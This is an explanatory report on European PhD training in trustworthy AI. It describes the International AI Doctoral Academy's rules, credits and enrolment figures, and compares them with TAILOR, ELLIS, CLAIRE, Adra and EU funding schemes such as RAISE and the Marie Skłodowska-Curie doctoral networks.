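# The International AI Doctoral Academy and European PhD training in trustworthy AI

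## What is the International AI Doctoral Academy, and what does it offer a PhD student?

The International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) is an alliance of universities, research institutes and companies that offer AI courses to one another's doctoral students. It awards no degrees, so a student stays enrolled at a home university, takes some courses elsewhere through AIDA, and can earn a certificate that lists them. Five EU-funded projects founded AIDA, which began work in November 2021.

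All five projects answered the EU's ICT-48 call for proposals and began in 2020. Four were research networks: AI4Media worked on AI for media and society, ELISE on machine learning, HumanE-AI Net on systems that add to human intelligence instead of replacing it, and TAILOR on trustworthy AI. The fifth, VISION, coordinated the other four. VISION's partners thought Europe's AI researchers were too scattered to make good progress on problems that cut across fields, according to the project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

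In EU policy, "trustworthy AI" means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. An expert group appointed by the Commission wrote this definition in 2019 and turned it into seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It overlaps with trustworthy AI on robustness and human oversight, but the two have different aims. For example, making a bank's lending model easier to explain to a rejected applicant is trustworthy AI work, though few people would call it AI safety. Research on whether a model behaves well only while it is being tested is clearly AI safety.

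### Members, votes and money

*IAIDA organisation and curriculum design* (Pitas, Koroni and colleagues, 2021) set out draft rules for AIDA in February 2021, about eight months before the launch. The memorandum of understanding that members would sign was still in legal preparation, and TAILOR had people on AIDA's committees but had not formally joined. It did join, and *International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)* (Pitas, 2021) named it among the founders soon after the launch. The draft reserved founding membership for universities, but the Idiap Research Institute's launch notice, *AIDA*, presents Idiap, a Swiss institute, as a founding member, so the signed text may differ from the draft.

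Under the draft, a university with doctoral studies in AI joins as a full member if it is in the EU or in a country associated with the EU's research programmes. The ICT-48 universities that signed first are also founding members. Universities elsewhere become associate members, and research institutes and companies have a separate category.

Only full members vote in the General Assembly, AIDA's highest body, where each has one representative. Companies cannot vote there, but they can send people to courses, host training, and help elect an advisory board on research and innovation. The assembly elects a five-member Management Board to run AIDA for four years, and a coordinator, the university that hosts the administration. Under the draft, the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki would serve the first term as coordinator, and Pitas, a professor there, confirmed after the launch that it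 had that role.

Until the end of 2024, the draft tied AIDA closely to the ICT-48 projects. Only representatives of those projects could stand for the Management Board, and AIDA had to help the projects meet their contractual obligations on AI education. This affects how to interpret AIDA's statistics, because most of them come from projects that had to deliver results to the Commission.

Membership is free in principle, and members bear their own costs. The student or the university that sends them pays for taking part in a course, and the university that gives the course pays for running it. Under the draft, the coordinator would handle the shared administration (the website, mailing lists and record-keeping) as a funded project. Most of the money would come from the ICT-48 projects while they lasted, and the rest from sources such as donations or sponsorship.

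### One course, from registration to certificate

Suppose a doctoral student at a member university in Italy wants to learn about continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without losing what it learned before, but nobody in her department teaches it. The form lecturers use to propose courses to AIDA includes a sample course on this subject. The sample course is free and has eight two-hour lectures, with room for 50 people from inside or outside AIDA.

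Under the procedure Pitas and colleagues described, a PhD student first registers as an AIDA student through the coordinator in Thessaloniki. She then asks for a place on a course, her supervisor confirms the request, and the lecturer handles the paperwork at the host university. The lecturer tells the coordinator that the student has registered and, at the end, whether she completed the course successfully.

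A course counts towards a student's doctorate only if the host university awards credits for it and her home university recognises them, and AIDA cannot compel either to do so. Under the 2021 curriculum, a 16-hour short course was worth 1.5 credits on the European scale, on which 60 credits make up a year of full-time study. A semester course of 40 to 70 hours was worth 5 to 7 credits.

The coordinator issues the Certificate of Course Attendance only after a student has collected a minimum number of credits. The 2021 plan had three versions of the certificate (AI core, AI and media, AI and society), each with its own mix of required and elective courses. Pitas and colleagues wrote the thresholds as the letters S, X, Y and Z, for the Management Board to set later. It's also unclear how a student reaches the minimum if her hosts choose not to award credits. The certificate records attendance,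 and her own university alone is responsible for her degree.

The founders knew that recognition was the weak point, and one of their four objectives was to work towards a charter under which European universities would accept one another's doctoral credits. Bouchagiar (2023), in *AIDA*, still left that charter to future efforts.

The main benefit is access to teaching, which is probably most useful to students in small departments. Much of it doesn't require AIDA membership, since many short courses are open to anyone who signs up. But semester courses are open only to AIDA students, according to AI4AGRI's *AIDA a European initiative aimed at promoting PhD level AI education* (2024), a notice from a Romanian research project on AI in agriculture. AIDA also runs summer schools and a series of talks by senior researchers, and it collects slides, videos and other teaching material on its website.

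### Growth since the launch

AIDA launched on 3 November 2021 with 67 members: 50 universities and 17 research institutes and companies. Three months later it had 73, according to AI4Media's *A successful launch of the International Doctoral Academy on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By the summer of 2024 it had 80 members in 27 countries, including 60 academic institutions.

The best figures on students and courses date from August 2024, when AI4Media's grant ended. The project's final summary on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, lists 160 lecturers, 243 students, 82 courses and more than 320 educational resources. Bravo and Carola (2024), in *Final report on dissemination and communication activities*, give nearly the same numbers (158 lecturers and 239 students) and add that over 3,300 students, researchers and professionals had attended the courses.

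The latest count comes from an email to lecturers, *Call for Fall 2025 / Winter 2026 AIDA course or seasonal school proposals* (Efi P, 2025). It reported 55 short courses and 44 semester courses over four years, with more than 3,500 registrants, plus 14 summer schools with 700. That is 99 courses, compared with 82 a year earlier, though the earlier figure covered "various formats" and may have included some of the summer schools.

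Far more people register for courses than enroll as AIDA students. An AIDA student is a PhD student, postdoctoral researcher or possibly master's student at a member institution who has enrolled with AIDA. A registrant is anyone, from anywhere, who signed up for a course, and a person who signs up for three courses may well count three times. Even if each of the 243 AIDA students had taken five courses, they would account for little more than a third of the 3,300 attendances. Most of AIDA's audience is therefore probably people outside the scheme who came for a single short course.

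243 students is a small number relative to the membership. After nearly three years, there are about four, including postdocs, for each academic member. AIDA's organisers have counted members, lecturers, courses and sign-ups, but these figures don't show how many people finished a course, received credit for it at their home institution or earned the certificate. Those numbers would be a far better measure of what AIDA adds to a doctorate.

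### AI4Media's targets and its exchange programme

AI4Media had promised the Commission a PhD programme with numerical targets. In February 2021, Pitas and colleagues reported early progress on these targets, sometimes generously. They marked the goal of establishing a PhD programme as fully complete based on their own report, while students were still enrolling by emailing lecturers. They also counted students who had only expressed interest as progress towards the enrolment targets. The table compares the targets with the closest later results.

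| Target | Progress in February 2021 | Closest later result | Why they don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 PhD students with AI4Media funding and over 30 with other funding | 6 and 8 students interested | 243 AIDA students by August 2024 (CORDIS) | The total can include postdocs and master's students, and has no split by source of funding |
| Over 100 secondments, more than 35% of them between research and industry | 3 planned | 88 funded exchanges by August 2024 (CORDIS) | Exchanges were not only for PhD students, and unfunded ones may be missing |
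| 4 summer schools | 3 planned | 14 by September 2025 (Efi P) | The later count covers all of AIDA and runs a year past the end of AI4Media |
| Over 30 new or enriched courses from AI4Media partners | 6 on offer | 82 courses by August 2024 (CORDIS) | The later count covers all of AIDA and can include existing courses that hosts opened up |

AI4Media very likely met its enrolment target in some form, because the total of 243 is more than four times the 55 or so students it had aimed for. The total doesn't show how many were PhD students whom AI4Media or its partners had recruited.

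The secondments are harder to judge. Through the AI4Media Junior Fellows Exchange Program, a researcher could work with another institution for one to three months in person, or for any length of time online. The home institution kept paying the researcher's salary, and AI4Media covered some of the costs of physical visits. A fellow who presented joint work at a top conference could get up to 500 euros towards the trip. AI4Media expected a two-page report at the end of the exchange.

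The count of 88 funded exchanges is below the target of 100, though a full count could be higher because online exchanges needed no funding. The target was part of an objective on secondments for PhD students, but the programme also took master's students, postdocs and senior researchers, according to a booklet of participants' accounts (AI4Media, 2023). The number of PhD students who went on a funded exchange could therefore be well under 88. The pandemic also held the programme back at the start, and Pitas and colleagues proposed "virtual secondments" as a remedy. Online exchanges cost little and are easy to arrange, but they offer less than AI4Media had promised, particularly for a student hoping to get to know a company from the inside.

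The programme belonged to AI4Media, and either the sending or the receiving institution had to be one of its 30 full partners. A student moving between two AIDA universities outside that group didn't qualify.

### AIDA's position in 2026

AIDA has kept going since the ICT-48 funding ran out in 2024, at least as an organiser of courses. The September 2025 email was a call for proposals for the coming semester, and in August 2026 AIDA held a five-day summer school in Hungary with the University of Debrecen. The university announced the school in *AIDA AICET 2026* and reported on it afterwards in *Professional Exchange on Artificial Intelligence*.

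AIDA now looks more open than originally planned. In 2021 its lecturers were to come from member universities. By 2025 anyone with a PhD and suitable experience in AI could offer a course, even if their institution wasn't a member, and the lecturer or host university set any fee. AIDA listed the course on its website and advertised it for free. This model is cheap to run, and it moves AIDA some way from being an alliance of universities towards being a service that selects and advertises courses.

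It is not clear who pays for the remaining administration. AI4Media told the Commission that it had "ensured the sustainability" of AIDA. Bravo and Carola were more guarded, writing of intensified efforts to explore options, including new funding and partnerships, and referring readers to a separate sustainability plan. AI4Media's *Public Reports* includes neither that plan nor the final report on AIDA's courses and exchanges, the two documents most likely to answer the open questions about money and results. The 2025 email names no funder, but it directs proposals to staff at the universities of Florence and Thessaloniki, so those universities are probably absorbing much of the cost in staff time.

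AIDA's legal form is just as uncertain. Bouchagiar called it a non-profit organisation, as did Bravo and Carola, but neither source gave a country of registration. The draft reads more like an agreement between universities than the statutes of an independent body, because management follows the coordinator's own rules and the coordinator issues certificates on behalf of the "cooperation". If AIDA has no legal personality, a member university has to hold any grants and employ any staff on its behalf.

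The draft memorandum was valid for five years, from 2021 to 2026, and the General Assembly could extend it. If the signed version kept that term, it is expiring about now. Neither the project's reports nor the 2025 email mentions an extension, and it is unknown whether the assembly has voted on one. A lapse would do limited damage to a student, because her courses, credits and degree all come from universities and would continue without AIDA. She would lose the shared listings and the office that issues her certificate.

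## How do TAILOR and ELLIS train researchers, and how does AIDA compare?

AIDA shares courses and leaves the rest of a doctorate to the student's own university. TAILOR and ELLIS tried to influence students' research as well. TAILOR, one of AIDA's founders, paid for visits between laboratories and planned a common PhD curriculum. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine-learning researchers. Every student in its doctoral programme has two advisors, and nearly all spend at least six months working with the second advisor.

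### TAILOR's schools and research visits

TAILOR ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to the University of Oxford, one of its partners. It had 54 partners in 20 countries, and its first progress summary on CORDIS reports that about 100 other laboratories had joined the wider network. Its researchers wanted to make AI more trustworthy by combining machine learning with optimisation and reasoning. TAILOR offered summer schools, online material and travel money to people who already had a place elsewhere, and did not admit doctoral students centrally.

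The pandemic kept TAILOR's members from meeting in person for the first 18 months. TAILOR had planned to hold its first summer school in Bologna but moved it online, where it ran for two days in September 2021. The second was a five-day school on explainable and trustworthy AI in Barcelona in June 2022. AI4Europe, a website for European AI resources, lists it as a joint event with the Advanced Course on AI, a long-running school of the European Association for AI (EurAI).

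TAILOR then moved its schools into a much larger event. The fourth TAILOR school was part of EurAI's annual summer school in Athens in July 2024, according to *European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence & Advanced Course on Artificial Intelligence*. The Athens event offered 30 week-long courses over two weeks, and TU Delft told its researchers that anyone from a TAILOR organisation could register for free. The third TAILOR school was originally planned for Lancaster but was probably part of the same annual event in Slovenia in 2023. The Slovenian event had over 630 participants, about 50 of them online, according to the University of Primorska's *Artificial intelligence brought together more than 600 participants*. TAILOR's share of those participants is unknown.

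The Connectivity Fund came closer to research training than the schools did. Under the rules in TAILOR's *Connectivity Fund*, it paid for visits of 1 to 12 months, and exactly one of the home and host laboratories had to belong to TAILOR. Applicants had to live in Europe, have a letter of invitation from the host, and show publications or some other involvement in AI research. The stated aim was to help young researchers gain experience in excellent laboratories. AI4Media's programme, by comparison, limited in-person exchanges to three months.

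PhD students were among those who won funding in the TAILOR Connectivity Fund's April 2022 round, according to AI4Europe's *New Projects Funded by TAILOR Connectivity Fund* (2022). The fund took its last applications in April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*. It's unclear how many visits it paid for, or how many were by doctoral students.

TAILOR's online training work focused mostly on tools for lecturers. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol led much of this work. Their *Training Platform Beta* describes a publishing platform on which a lecturer writes material once and software turns it into web pages, PDFs, slides or notebooks with runnable code. TAILOR planned to follow this with open online courses by August 2023. It also put recordings of the first summer school and a handbook of trustworthy AI terms on AI4Europe, where anyone could use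 them.

### The PhD curriculum that TAILOR planned

TAILOR's most ambitious idea for doctoral training was a common curriculum. It would set out what a doctoral student should study and be able to do to know trustworthy AI well (TAILOR, 2021). The first step was to produce a report, D9.5, on what the partners already taught.

For *Mapping of AI-oriented PhD programmes at TAILOR partners*, Sokol and Flach first searched the web for structured doctoral training at the partners listed in TAILOR's grant proposal, such as taught courses, a set research curriculum or recruitment in cohorts. They read only pages in English but included courses in any language. They then sent the results to the partners with a short online form for corrections, due by 19 May 2021, and emailed those for whom they still had no information.

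The study excluded ten of the 54 partners because they were companies, such as Volkswagen and Bosch, or bodies that don't teach, such as the Dutch statistics office. Sokol and Flach concluded that the other 44 all offered relevant PhD-level training.

The count of 44 is generous. The entry for La Sapienza in Rome is detailed. It describes Italy's national PhD in AI, which has five branches (health, agriculture, security, industry and society) led by different universities, and lists dozens of courses. But much of the entry for the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence is a list of research departments, and many other entries contain little more than a partner's name. The count is good evidence that some doctoral training existed almost everywhere in the network, but it is a poor measure of how much each place offered.

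Sokol and Flach found more variety than they had expected, and they thought a single fixed syllabus would not suit it, so they proposed a "topic forest". Each tree would cover one area of AI, and each branch would be a sequence of topics within that area. Students would earn a badge at each stage of a branch and a special badge for completing it.

There would be seven trees, matching the seven tracks into which Sokol and Flach sorted existing programmes:

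- statistics
- machine learning
- data science and data engineering
- robotics
- perception, which covers images, speech and text
- knowledge representation and reasoning
- interaction between humans and AI

The data track, for example, had stages for governance, storage and processing, preparation, and analysis, so a student might have earned a badge for data governance and then moved on to the later stages. Each badge would set the minimum training in its topic, and universities could teach more. Applied programmes, such as those in medical imaging, could add their own units to the core badges and make some badges compulsory. Sokol and Flach thought, for instance, that any PhD programme working with personal data should require training in privacy.

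Badges would let universities compare what their students had learned without first agreeing on common degree rules. Sokol and Flach saw the main difficulty as deciding how broad a topic each badge should cover. A single badge for "machine learning" would reveal very little about a student, while a badge for every algorithm would be unmanageable. They also left open who would examine students and award the badges. That may well have been the harder problem, since AIDA never got its members to agree to recognise one another's credits, and universities are much more familiar with credits than with badges.

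A follow-up report on the curriculum itself, D9.6, was due in February 2022. In November 2021 TAILOR was still asking partners for ideas. Its public list of training reports has an entry for D9.6 but no document. That is only weak evidence that nobody finished the report, since the list looks out of date and still places the third summer school in Lancaster. But there is no public sign that a university adopted the curriculum or that a student ever earned a badge, so the scheme most likely remained a proposal.

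The mapping could still have been useful to AIDA, because Sokol and Flach planned a machine-readable version for AIDA and AI4Media to reuse. However, AIDA's catalogue lists courses that students from elsewhere can join, whereas Sokol and Flach recorded what each partner taught, whether or not outsiders could attend.

### How a student joins ELLIS

ELLIS started its PhD programme in 2020 and describes it as a "meta" programme, meaning that, like AIDA, it supplements ordinary doctorates. A university admits the student, sets the rules and awards the degree, and the advisors pay for the position from their own funds. ELLIS contributes only small travel grants.

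ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details* describes two ways to enter the program, central recruiting and nomination. Central recruiting happens each autumn and lets a prospective student approach many advisors with a single application. The applicant sends a two-page letter, a CV, university transcripts and the names of two or three referees. Evaluators from the network screen the applications and draw up a shortlist.

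Advisors then interview the shortlisted candidates and hire under their own university's rules. In the 2025/26 round, according to ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process*, they had until 1 May to report accepted offers. The student and main advisor then had until 15 September to find a second advisor and sign a letter of intent covering funding, the exchange and graduation. If the university rejects the student, the ELLIS place lapses. Some universities, including Oxford, have their own early deadlines, so applicants who don't apply there in parallel risk losing a year.

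Nomination is for people already in the network. A Fellow or Scholar (titles that ELLIS gives to selected researchers) or a faculty member of a local ELLIS unit can nominate a PhD student at any time of year. Postdocs can join only by nomination. A nominated student already has a position and a main advisor, so ELLIS changes less for her than for someone who found her position through the central call. She mainly gains the second advisor, the exchange and the contacts.

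### What ELLIS asks of its students

The rules depend on which of three tracks students take. On the academic track, which 83% of students have chosen, each student's two advisors work in different countries, and students must spend at least six months with their second advisor. They can split that time into several visits.

On the industry track (13%), the second advisor works at a company's research laboratory in Europe. The student spends at least half her time at the university and at least six months in total with the company, for example two days a week. The university and company can be in the same city. ELLIS doesn't arrange these partnerships, so the track depends on existing collaborations.

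The interdisciplinary track (4%) pairs an AI researcher with a tenured academic in an unrelated field such as biology or law. It also has the only real exception to the six-month rule. If both advisors work at the same university, regular meetings can replace the visit, and ELLIS encourages but does not require a month abroad.

ELLIS expects students on all tracks to publish in leading venues, which for most means the top conferences in machine learning and related fields. Interdisciplinary students can publish in the best venues of their second advisor's field if the programme's PhD committee approves. Students who meet the terms of their letter of intent graduate with an ELLIS certificate and ELLIS membership, alongside their university degree.

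ELLIS demands much more of students than AIDA does, and its demands push them towards a particular kind of career. Six months abroad is easier for someone without children or other caring duties, and expecting papers at top conferences favours topics that produce results quickly. Neither demand is unusual in an ambitious machine-learning group, but ELLIS builds both into its programme.

ELLIS units also ran eight winter and summer schools in 2025. Each drew between 70 and 200 people, for a total of about 1,040, based on attendance figures in ELLIS's annual report. One of the larger schools, in Saarbrücken, was on trustworthy AI. PhD students and postdocs run their own reading groups, and a yearly doctoral symposium brought nearly 180 people to Warsaw in 2025 and more than 100 to Lisbon in 2026.

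### Applicants, admissions and size

The latest ELLIS round attracted the most applicants so far. ELLIS (2026) reported in June 2026 that about 4,500 people had registered and 2,111 had completed an application, 43% more than the year before. Evaluators shortlisted 725 of them, and 121 were admitted, roughly one in 17 of those who completed an application and one in six of those shortlisted. Just over half of the new students are European nationals, and 26% are women.

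ELLIS reported 231 advisors who were hiring in its June 2026 announcement, but 321 in its annual report. Someone may have swapped two digits, and 231 is more plausible because ELLIS expected about 200 advisors in its call for the following round.

The size of the whole programme is also a little uncertain. ELLIS's information for applicants lists over 400 PhD students. The 2025 annual report gives 578 PhD students and postdocs in its key figures, but 437 admitted candidates in its chapter on the programme. The most recent figure, from June 2026, is about 500 students, which is a reasonable working number. The figures probably differ because postdocs, graduates and newly admitted students are counted in different ways.

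### AIDA, TAILOR and ELLIS compared

| | AIDA | TAILOR (2020–2024) | ELLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects students | The university giving the course, after the student's supervisor agrees | No central intake; researchers applied for visits and registered for schools | Advisors hire from a central shortlist or nominate their own students |
| Who supervises | The home university | The home university, with a host during visits | Two advisors, usually in different countries |
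| What is compulsory | Nothing, apart from a minimum of credits for the certificate | Nothing; the planned curriculum has no known users | At least six months with the second advisor, with one exception; ELLIS also expects papers in leading venues |
| What the student receives | Courses and a Certificate of Course Attendance | Schools, online material and paid visits | A certificate and ELLIS membership, besides the university's degree |
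| Who pays | The host university pays for teaching; the student or home university pays for taking part | TAILOR's EU grant paid for visits | The advisors, with small travel grants from ELLIS |
| Scale | 243 students by August 2024; over 3,500 course registrations by September 2025 | 54 partners and about 100 other laboratories; number of students unknown | About 500 students in June 2026, with 121 admitted in the latest round |

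AIDA reaches more people than ELLIS but does far less for each of them. If all 3,500 of AIDA's registrations were for 16-hour short courses, they would amount to roughly 56,000 hours of teaching over four years. If the 121 students in the latest ELLIS intake each spend six months with a second advisor, at 160 hours a month, that is about 116,000 hours from a single year's admissions. The AIDA figure is too low if many people took semester courses and too high if many dropped out, and an hour in a lecture is not equivalent to an hour of research in another laboratory. Still, ELLIS's exchanges almost certainly take up far more of each student's time than AIDA's courses do.

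ELLIS does not necessarily add more to European research in the same proportion, because its students are highly selected and many would have done a good PhD without it. The nominated ones had already started theirs. The difference made by the matching, the second advisor and the exchange can't be judged from a list of successful graduates. Long-run evidence is also scarce because the programme is young. It held its first alumni event only in August 2026, according to ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program*.

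ELLIS and AIDA also serve different places. A third of the people in the ELLIS programme are based mainly at institutions in Germany, and a student can join only where a suitable advisor works. AIDA's short courses have no such limit. A good one may be more useful to a student in a small department than to an ELLIS student in Tübingen or Zurich, who can probably find something similar nearby.

TAILOR's visits were a possible middle way, offering time in another laboratory without a second advisor, a yearly competition or a commitment for the whole doctorate. One side of each visit had to be outside the network, so some of the money went to laboratories that weren't members. But the visits ended when the single grant that funded TAILOR did.

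### Where the programmes overlap

TAILOR, ELLIS and AIDA overlapped in the students they trained. TAILOR and ELISE, the ICT-48 network linked to ELLIS, both helped to found AIDA, and some institutions were in more than one scheme. Sokol and Flach listed ELLIS units among the training on offer at two TAILOR partners, Freiburg and Inria Saclay. They also listed a doctoral course at the University of Pisa on continual learning, the same subject as the sample course on AIDA's proposal form. One course could therefore appear in both TAILOR's mapping and AIDA's catalogue, and one student could be in an ELLIS PhD while taking AIDA courses. Adding up the three sets of figures would count some people and courses twice.

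ELISE also gave mobility grants that helped pay for ELLIS exchanges. At Amsterdam, the host institution and an ELISE grant normally covered the six-month exchange on the academic track, according to ELLIS Amsterdam's *ELLIS PhD & Postdoc Program*. So the EU helped pay for the most demanding part of the ELLIS programme, even though advisors funded the doctorates.

ELISE's funding ended in 2024, but ELLIS had other sources by then. The EU projects ELIAS and ELLIOT support its PhD programme until 2027 and 2029 respectively, and G-Research, a quantitative research firm, pays for scholarships through 2028. ELLIS has kept recruiting without a break as one grant replaced another. AIDA's members pay most of its costs, so it would struggle to offer paid exchanges on the same basis.

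## What do CLAIRE and Adra do for doctoral training under EU policy?

ELLIS has kept its programme going partly with EU grants. CLAIRE and Adra try to influence what such grants pay for. CLAIRE is an association of AI laboratories. Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, represents industry and researchers in a funding partnership with the European Commission. Neither enrols or supervises doctoral students, so they affect PhD students mostly through the research projects that might employ those students.

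### CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, began in June 2018. Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence founded it, according to DFKI's *CAIRNE*. They wanted "AI made in Europe" to become as well known as CERN, the particle physics laboratory, with an emphasis on human-centred AI. Five years later the network had more than 470 laboratories, according to ZHAW, the Swiss university that hosts one of its offices. The association changed its acronym to CAIRNE on 1 October 2024 but kept its full name, according to L3S, a German member research centre.

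CLAIRE describes itself as a non-profit association that sells no AI products or services. It speaks for its members, runs events, brings together laboratories in different countries and joins EU projects.

CLAIRE's biggest contribution to doctoral training probably came through two of the projects that founded AIDA. ZHAW's *TAILOR* calls TAILOR a "brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative", and CLAIRE's *Projects & Collaborations* says that VISION, the coordinating project, was based on CLAIRE's aims. Both accounts come from CLAIRE or a close partner, so they may overstate its role. But CLAIRE clearly had some influence on the group of projects that set up AIDA, since Hoos led VISION while chairing CLAIRE's board.

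CLAIRE supports doctoral students through its Rising Researchers Network, which is also open to postdocs and some master's students. The network had 261 listed members in about 2024. They meet online, run journal clubs and coding competitions, and practise presenting their work in short talks. A yearly contest selects good papers by junior researchers, which CLAIRE publicises in its newsletter and on its website. The network also once obtained five free places at a summer school on AI for games.

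The network had 261 members, about as many as AIDA had students, but membership involves much less. To join, a student sends an email, fills in a short form and signs up as a CLAIRE supporter. She gets contacts and some practice at presenting, which can matter a lot to someone in a small department, but no courses, credits or second supervisor. It's unclear how active the network has been since the name change.

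### Adra and the €2.6 billion

CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI founded Adra on 21 May 2021 with two bodies closer to industry, the Big Data Value Association (BDVA) and euRobotics. On 23 June Adra signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commission, according to HiPEAC's *The AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra)*. The memorandum launched a partnership within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027.

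CLAIRE announced that the partnership's two sides would jointly invest €2.6 billion, and *Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the same figure as the partnership's budget. The partnership is "co-programmed", meaning that the Commission funds projects through its own Horizon Europe calls and the private side commits its own research spending. Adra doesn't distribute this money, and students and professors can't apply to it for scholarships or Horizon grants. It is unknown how much of the €2.6 billion has paid for doctoral researchers.

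### From Adra's research agenda to a PhD position

Adra's main way of influencing EU funding is its Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda, which recommends topics for the Commission to fund. Adra-e, an EU-funded support project, worked out a 12-month procedure for updating it. Rybacki (2025), in *Adra-e Sustainability Report*, describes the procedure, which makes up the first three steps between an idea and a PhD position:

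1. An editorial committee starts from the previous agenda, holds weekly meetings on new trends, consults experts and drafts a list of "Big Tickets", the broad areas it wants the EU to support.
2. A team works on each Big Ticket, using comments from workshops and consultations.
3. The editors revise the whole text and Adra publishes it.
4. The Commission writes a work programme, which sets the topics, budgets and conditions of Horizon Europe's calls. It can adopt Adra's recommendations, change them or ignore them.
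5. Groups of universities, institutes and companies send in proposals. Outside experts score them, and the Commission funds the best.
6. A university in a winning group hires researchers with its share of the grant, and some of them may be PhD students.

Adra controls only the first three steps, but it also helps applicants before the fifth. In January 2026, for example, Adra, the Commission and national advisers held a one-day event in Brussels where applicants could hear about the year's calls and look for partners.

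Adra's influence is hardest to judge at the fourth step. In *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*, Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2026) present Horizon Europe's 2021–22 work programme as aligned with Adra's vision and list trustworthy AI among the topics it covered. But they are the agenda's own editors, and the Commission, which had been promoting trustworthy AI since at least 2019, could have chosen the topic without them.

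The Commission also influenced the agenda by contributing to it, and Heintz and colleagues match each Big Ticket to strategies that the Commission had already published. Their edition is dated January 2026, too late to shape the €222 million group of calls on AI, data and robotics that the Commission published in December 2025. An earlier version, apparently from February 2024, could have done so.

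Researchers who train PhD students have a say in the agenda. Fredrik Heintz works at Linköping University, which led TAILOR, and both Irgens and Slusallek contributed. But they share the agenda with companies and robotics groups, which often prioritize getting products into use.

### What Adra and Adra-e did about skills

Skills are one of the agenda's six missions. Heintz and colleagues want a European approach that runs from primary school to the job market, and they worry most about highly skilled people leaving for the United States. They propose a "Circulate-Back" scheme of fellowships, start-up visas and simpler rules on company shares to bring researchers and founders back to Europe for two or three years. They also suggest lending researchers to small companies for short periods and building shared facilities where students and scientists could join field trials.

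A returning postdoc could benefit from the fellowships, and a PhD student could benefit from the field trials. But both are recommendations, and the agenda's main recommendations for 2025–27 don't include a doctoral programme. The education section of those recommendations is mostly about workers learning to use AI and robots safely.

Adra-e ran from July 2022 to June 2025 (University of Galway, *Adra-e project*) and had 15 partners (DFKI, *Adra-e*). Its main educational product was an online Awareness Centre with more than 100 webinars, articles and toolkits for a general audience. Adra took over the centre when the project ended. Adra-e also planned an "alumni programme" for people from past EU projects rather than graduates of a course.

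There is no public evidence that Adra runs doctoral training or has a formal link to AIDA. The closest thing to a link is an advisory committee's suggestion, reported by Rybacki, that the Awareness Centre might work with "organisations like IDA (focused on training and education)". "IDA" could be a misprint for AIDA, but even then the suggestion was only an idea for future cooperation. Adra and AIDA are connected mainly through people and institutions. CLAIRE and ELLIS helped found Adra, and projects close to both helped found AIDA.

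### The Apply AI Strategy and RAISE

The Commission presented its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025 to speed up the use of AI in important industries. The strategy is a policy funded through separate programmes. Most of it has little to do with doctorates, but it shares a flagship, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), with the Commission's strategy for AI in science. RAISE is a "virtual institute" meant to pool computing power, data, funding and talent.

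The pilot phase of RAISE has €107 million, of which €75 million is for networks of excellence and doctoral networks, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). The €75 million appears to consist of €17 million for a network on AI itself, €30 million for doctoral networks, and €28 million for networks that apply AI to materials science, agriculture and environmental research.

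The €17 million "Science for AI" pilot is the closest of these to what ELLIS does. Leading institutes are to work as a distributed "European AI Institute" on fundamental research, with jointly supervised PhD students and postdocs, according to CORDIS's *Apply AI*. Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, a page run by national advisers on EU digital research, lists only four proposals for the pilot. Another topic in the same group of calls drew 105. The number may be low because Europe's strongest institutes joined forces, since few groups could meet the entry conditions. Two of the four proposals failed the formal checks. The Commission kept one for funding, with a score of 12.5 out of 15, and put the other in reserve. The results don't include the winner's name, and Ideal-ist estimates that the grant will be signed in mid-December 2026.

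RAISE has had a mixed reception. Nathan Benaich, an investor and co-author of the *State of AI* report, said after three sessions on RAISE that he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms", according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). University groups were more positive but wanted much more money. Science|Business also warned that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. That now looks too pessimistic for the Science for AI pilot, which could start in 2027. But in August 2026 the Commission was still recruiting an academic advisory board for RAISE, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

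### Marie Skłodowska-Curie doctoral networks

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) are the EU's most direct way of paying for PhDs. Their Doctoral Networks scheme funds groups of organisations that train students together. Applicants normally choose the subject, so a network on any part of AI can compete for funding.

The €30 million for RAISE doctoral networks funds proposals from this competition's reserve list. Applicants enter the ordinary 2026 MSCA call and say that they also want to be considered for RAISE. According to CORDIS's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science (RAISE pilot)*, the organisers then shortlist the best RAISE candidates from the MSCA reserve list, with requests totalling up to about three times the available budget. Experts judge how well each proposal fits the theme of AI in science, and the final ranking depends on that judgement and the original score.

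The theme requires each student to help develop a new AI method and use it to get results in another science, such as chemistry or ecology. A network that would publish only at AI conferences doesn't qualify, which rules out many of the theses that ELLIS students write. Those projects would need funding from the ordinary MSCA competition or elsewhere.

If three years of a student's salary, training and travel cost €250,000 to €300,000, the €30 million would pay for 100 to 120 doctorates, about as many as ELLIS admitted in its latest round. Applications closed on 24 November 2026, according to slides by Digital-AI-Finance, so the first students are unlikely to start before the second half of 2027.

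### AISHA, the AI skills academy

The Artificial Intelligence Skills Hub Academy (AISHA) has a similar name to AIDA but a different purpose. It runs from May 2026 to April 2030 with €7.0 million from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for the deployment of digital technology. It has 30 funded organisations and 12 associated partners in 17 countries, according to VUB's *Artificial Intelligence Skills Hub Academy*. The budget averages about €230,000 per funded organisation over the four years.

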